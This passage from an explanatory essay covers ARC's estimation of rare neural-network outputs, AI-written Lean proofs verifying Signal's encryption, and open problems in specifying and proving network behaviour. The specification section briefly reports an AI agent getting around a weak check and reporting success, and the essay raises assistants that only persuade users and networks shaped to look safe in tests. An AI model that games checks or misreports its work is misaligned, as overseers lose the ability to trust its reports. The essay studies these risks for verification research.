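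ARC does not allow its estimators to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 in all 100 tests. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but ARC's rule gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless the estimator also receives an explanation of why the output should be 1 on the untested inputs. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights and make no sense to a person, since only a program has to use it. The rule is meant for networks that training may have shaped to look safe in tests.

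The group's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any inputs. Their program describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which include means, covariances and higher-order terms that are zero for a normal distribution. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

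A small example shows why covariances matter. If x has a standard normal distribution, ReLU(x) has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and a third computes the ReLU of their difference, which is always 0. If a program treats the first two neurons as independent, it calculates a variance of 0.68 for the difference and, approximating the difference as normal, estimates the third neuron's mean as 0.33. With the covariance included, the program calculates a variance of 0 and correctly estimates the mean as 0. Tracking higher cumulants corrects subtler errors but takes more computation.

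For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their method reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², provided ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

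The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, and its error is averaged over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular one. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve it, calls estimation for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". However, the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that in earlier experiments on small language models, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

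Training gives a network structure that a random network lacks, and the estimator has to receive that structure as an explanation. In the worst case, someone could scramble the weights so thoroughly that no efficient program could learn more from them than from the network's outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to record the structure while training creates it. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this.

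ARC conjectures that whenever a heuristic estimate is far off, there is a structural reason that a better explanation could include. Even if this is true, a developer can't tell from an estimate whether the explanation behind it leaves out something important. Until developers can tell, a test set gives a stronger guarantee for any failure common enough to appear in it.

### Proofs written by AI

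AI systems might write proofs that are long and tedious. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Human experts and AI models wrote the specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system proved both versions insecure. The project took four weeks, whereas such work has historically taken teams of experts years.

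Google DeepMind's proof of Signal's encryption protocol is about 6.5 million lines long (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). Lean checks these lines, so readers don't have to trust them, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe the machine (Libnanews, *Signal*). The proof also takes the low-level encryption functions as given and doesn't cover the whole app. Google has not disclosed the cost (Infobae, *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026)), but a similar project suggests that proofs can be cheap. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify an encryption library that Signal uses, once it had the specifications and a set of trusted facts. The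 library's developers had needed three people and five months.

This progress carries over only partly to neural networks. Programmers write encryption code in small functions, each with a purpose and a reason why it works, and a proof can build on those reasons. A trained network comes with no such reasons, so an AI system would first have to find them. Some robust networks may also have no short proof of robustness. If every robust ReLU network had a short, easily checked proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Better AI can still help by finding mechanisms or writing better verifiers, as the success of Vibecheck shows.

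### Stating what a network should do

DeepMind's researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," they write, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples of what can go wrong when AI agents write and verify security software. In one program, the agents mixed up the order of values in a key derivation, yet the program passed every proof. Another program was correct for only one choice of parameters. In a third case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

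If an AI system wrote both the specification and the code, a mistake about the goal would appear in both. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri rejects this approach for that reason, comparing it to letting a candidate write their own exam (Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*).

Encryption is a favourable case because cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to stay secret. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of colour values show a cat, and there would be little need for a network if one existed. Researchers therefore prove properties they can write down, such as that a small change to the input does not alter the answer. The safety requirements for the collision-avoidance networks are an exception. Researchers can also specify the task exactly in board games, mathematics and physical simulations, all of which Wu and colleagues name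 as areas where their methods could apply.

People disagree about what property a guarantee for a general assistant should establish. ARC's plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or their consequences, and *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One difficulty is distinguishing an assistant that improves a user's situation from one that merely persuades the user that it has improved. A proof about the wrong function could certify an assistant that only persuades.

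### The missing results

Several specific results would extend the guarantees available today:

- A proof that ordinary training comes close to the best possible fit, with an error small enough to ignore, would justify confidence intervals for one patient's average outcome. It would still need assumptions about how smoothly that average varies.
- If theorists could prove how far a trained network's error rate can deviate from the predictions of learning mechanics, developers could bound average error before training and without holding out data.
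- A way to show that a small circuit matches a large network, without running a verifier on the whole network, would make it possible to prove properties of networks that are now out of reach.
- Compact proofs for larger transformers require a proven limit on the combined effect of the weights that no explanation covers. This limit would have to be much smaller than the sum of the worst cases.
- Estimators for deep, trained networks, with a known limit on their own error, would give the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure without billions of tests.
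- A test of whether a network reached an answer by its usual mechanism could give a warning about a single case under new conditions, such as the wolf on grass. ARC has worked towards such a test, but *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise conjecture.
- A formal description of the inputs a system will meet and of the correct answers to them would turn proofs that an answer stays the same into proofs that it is right.
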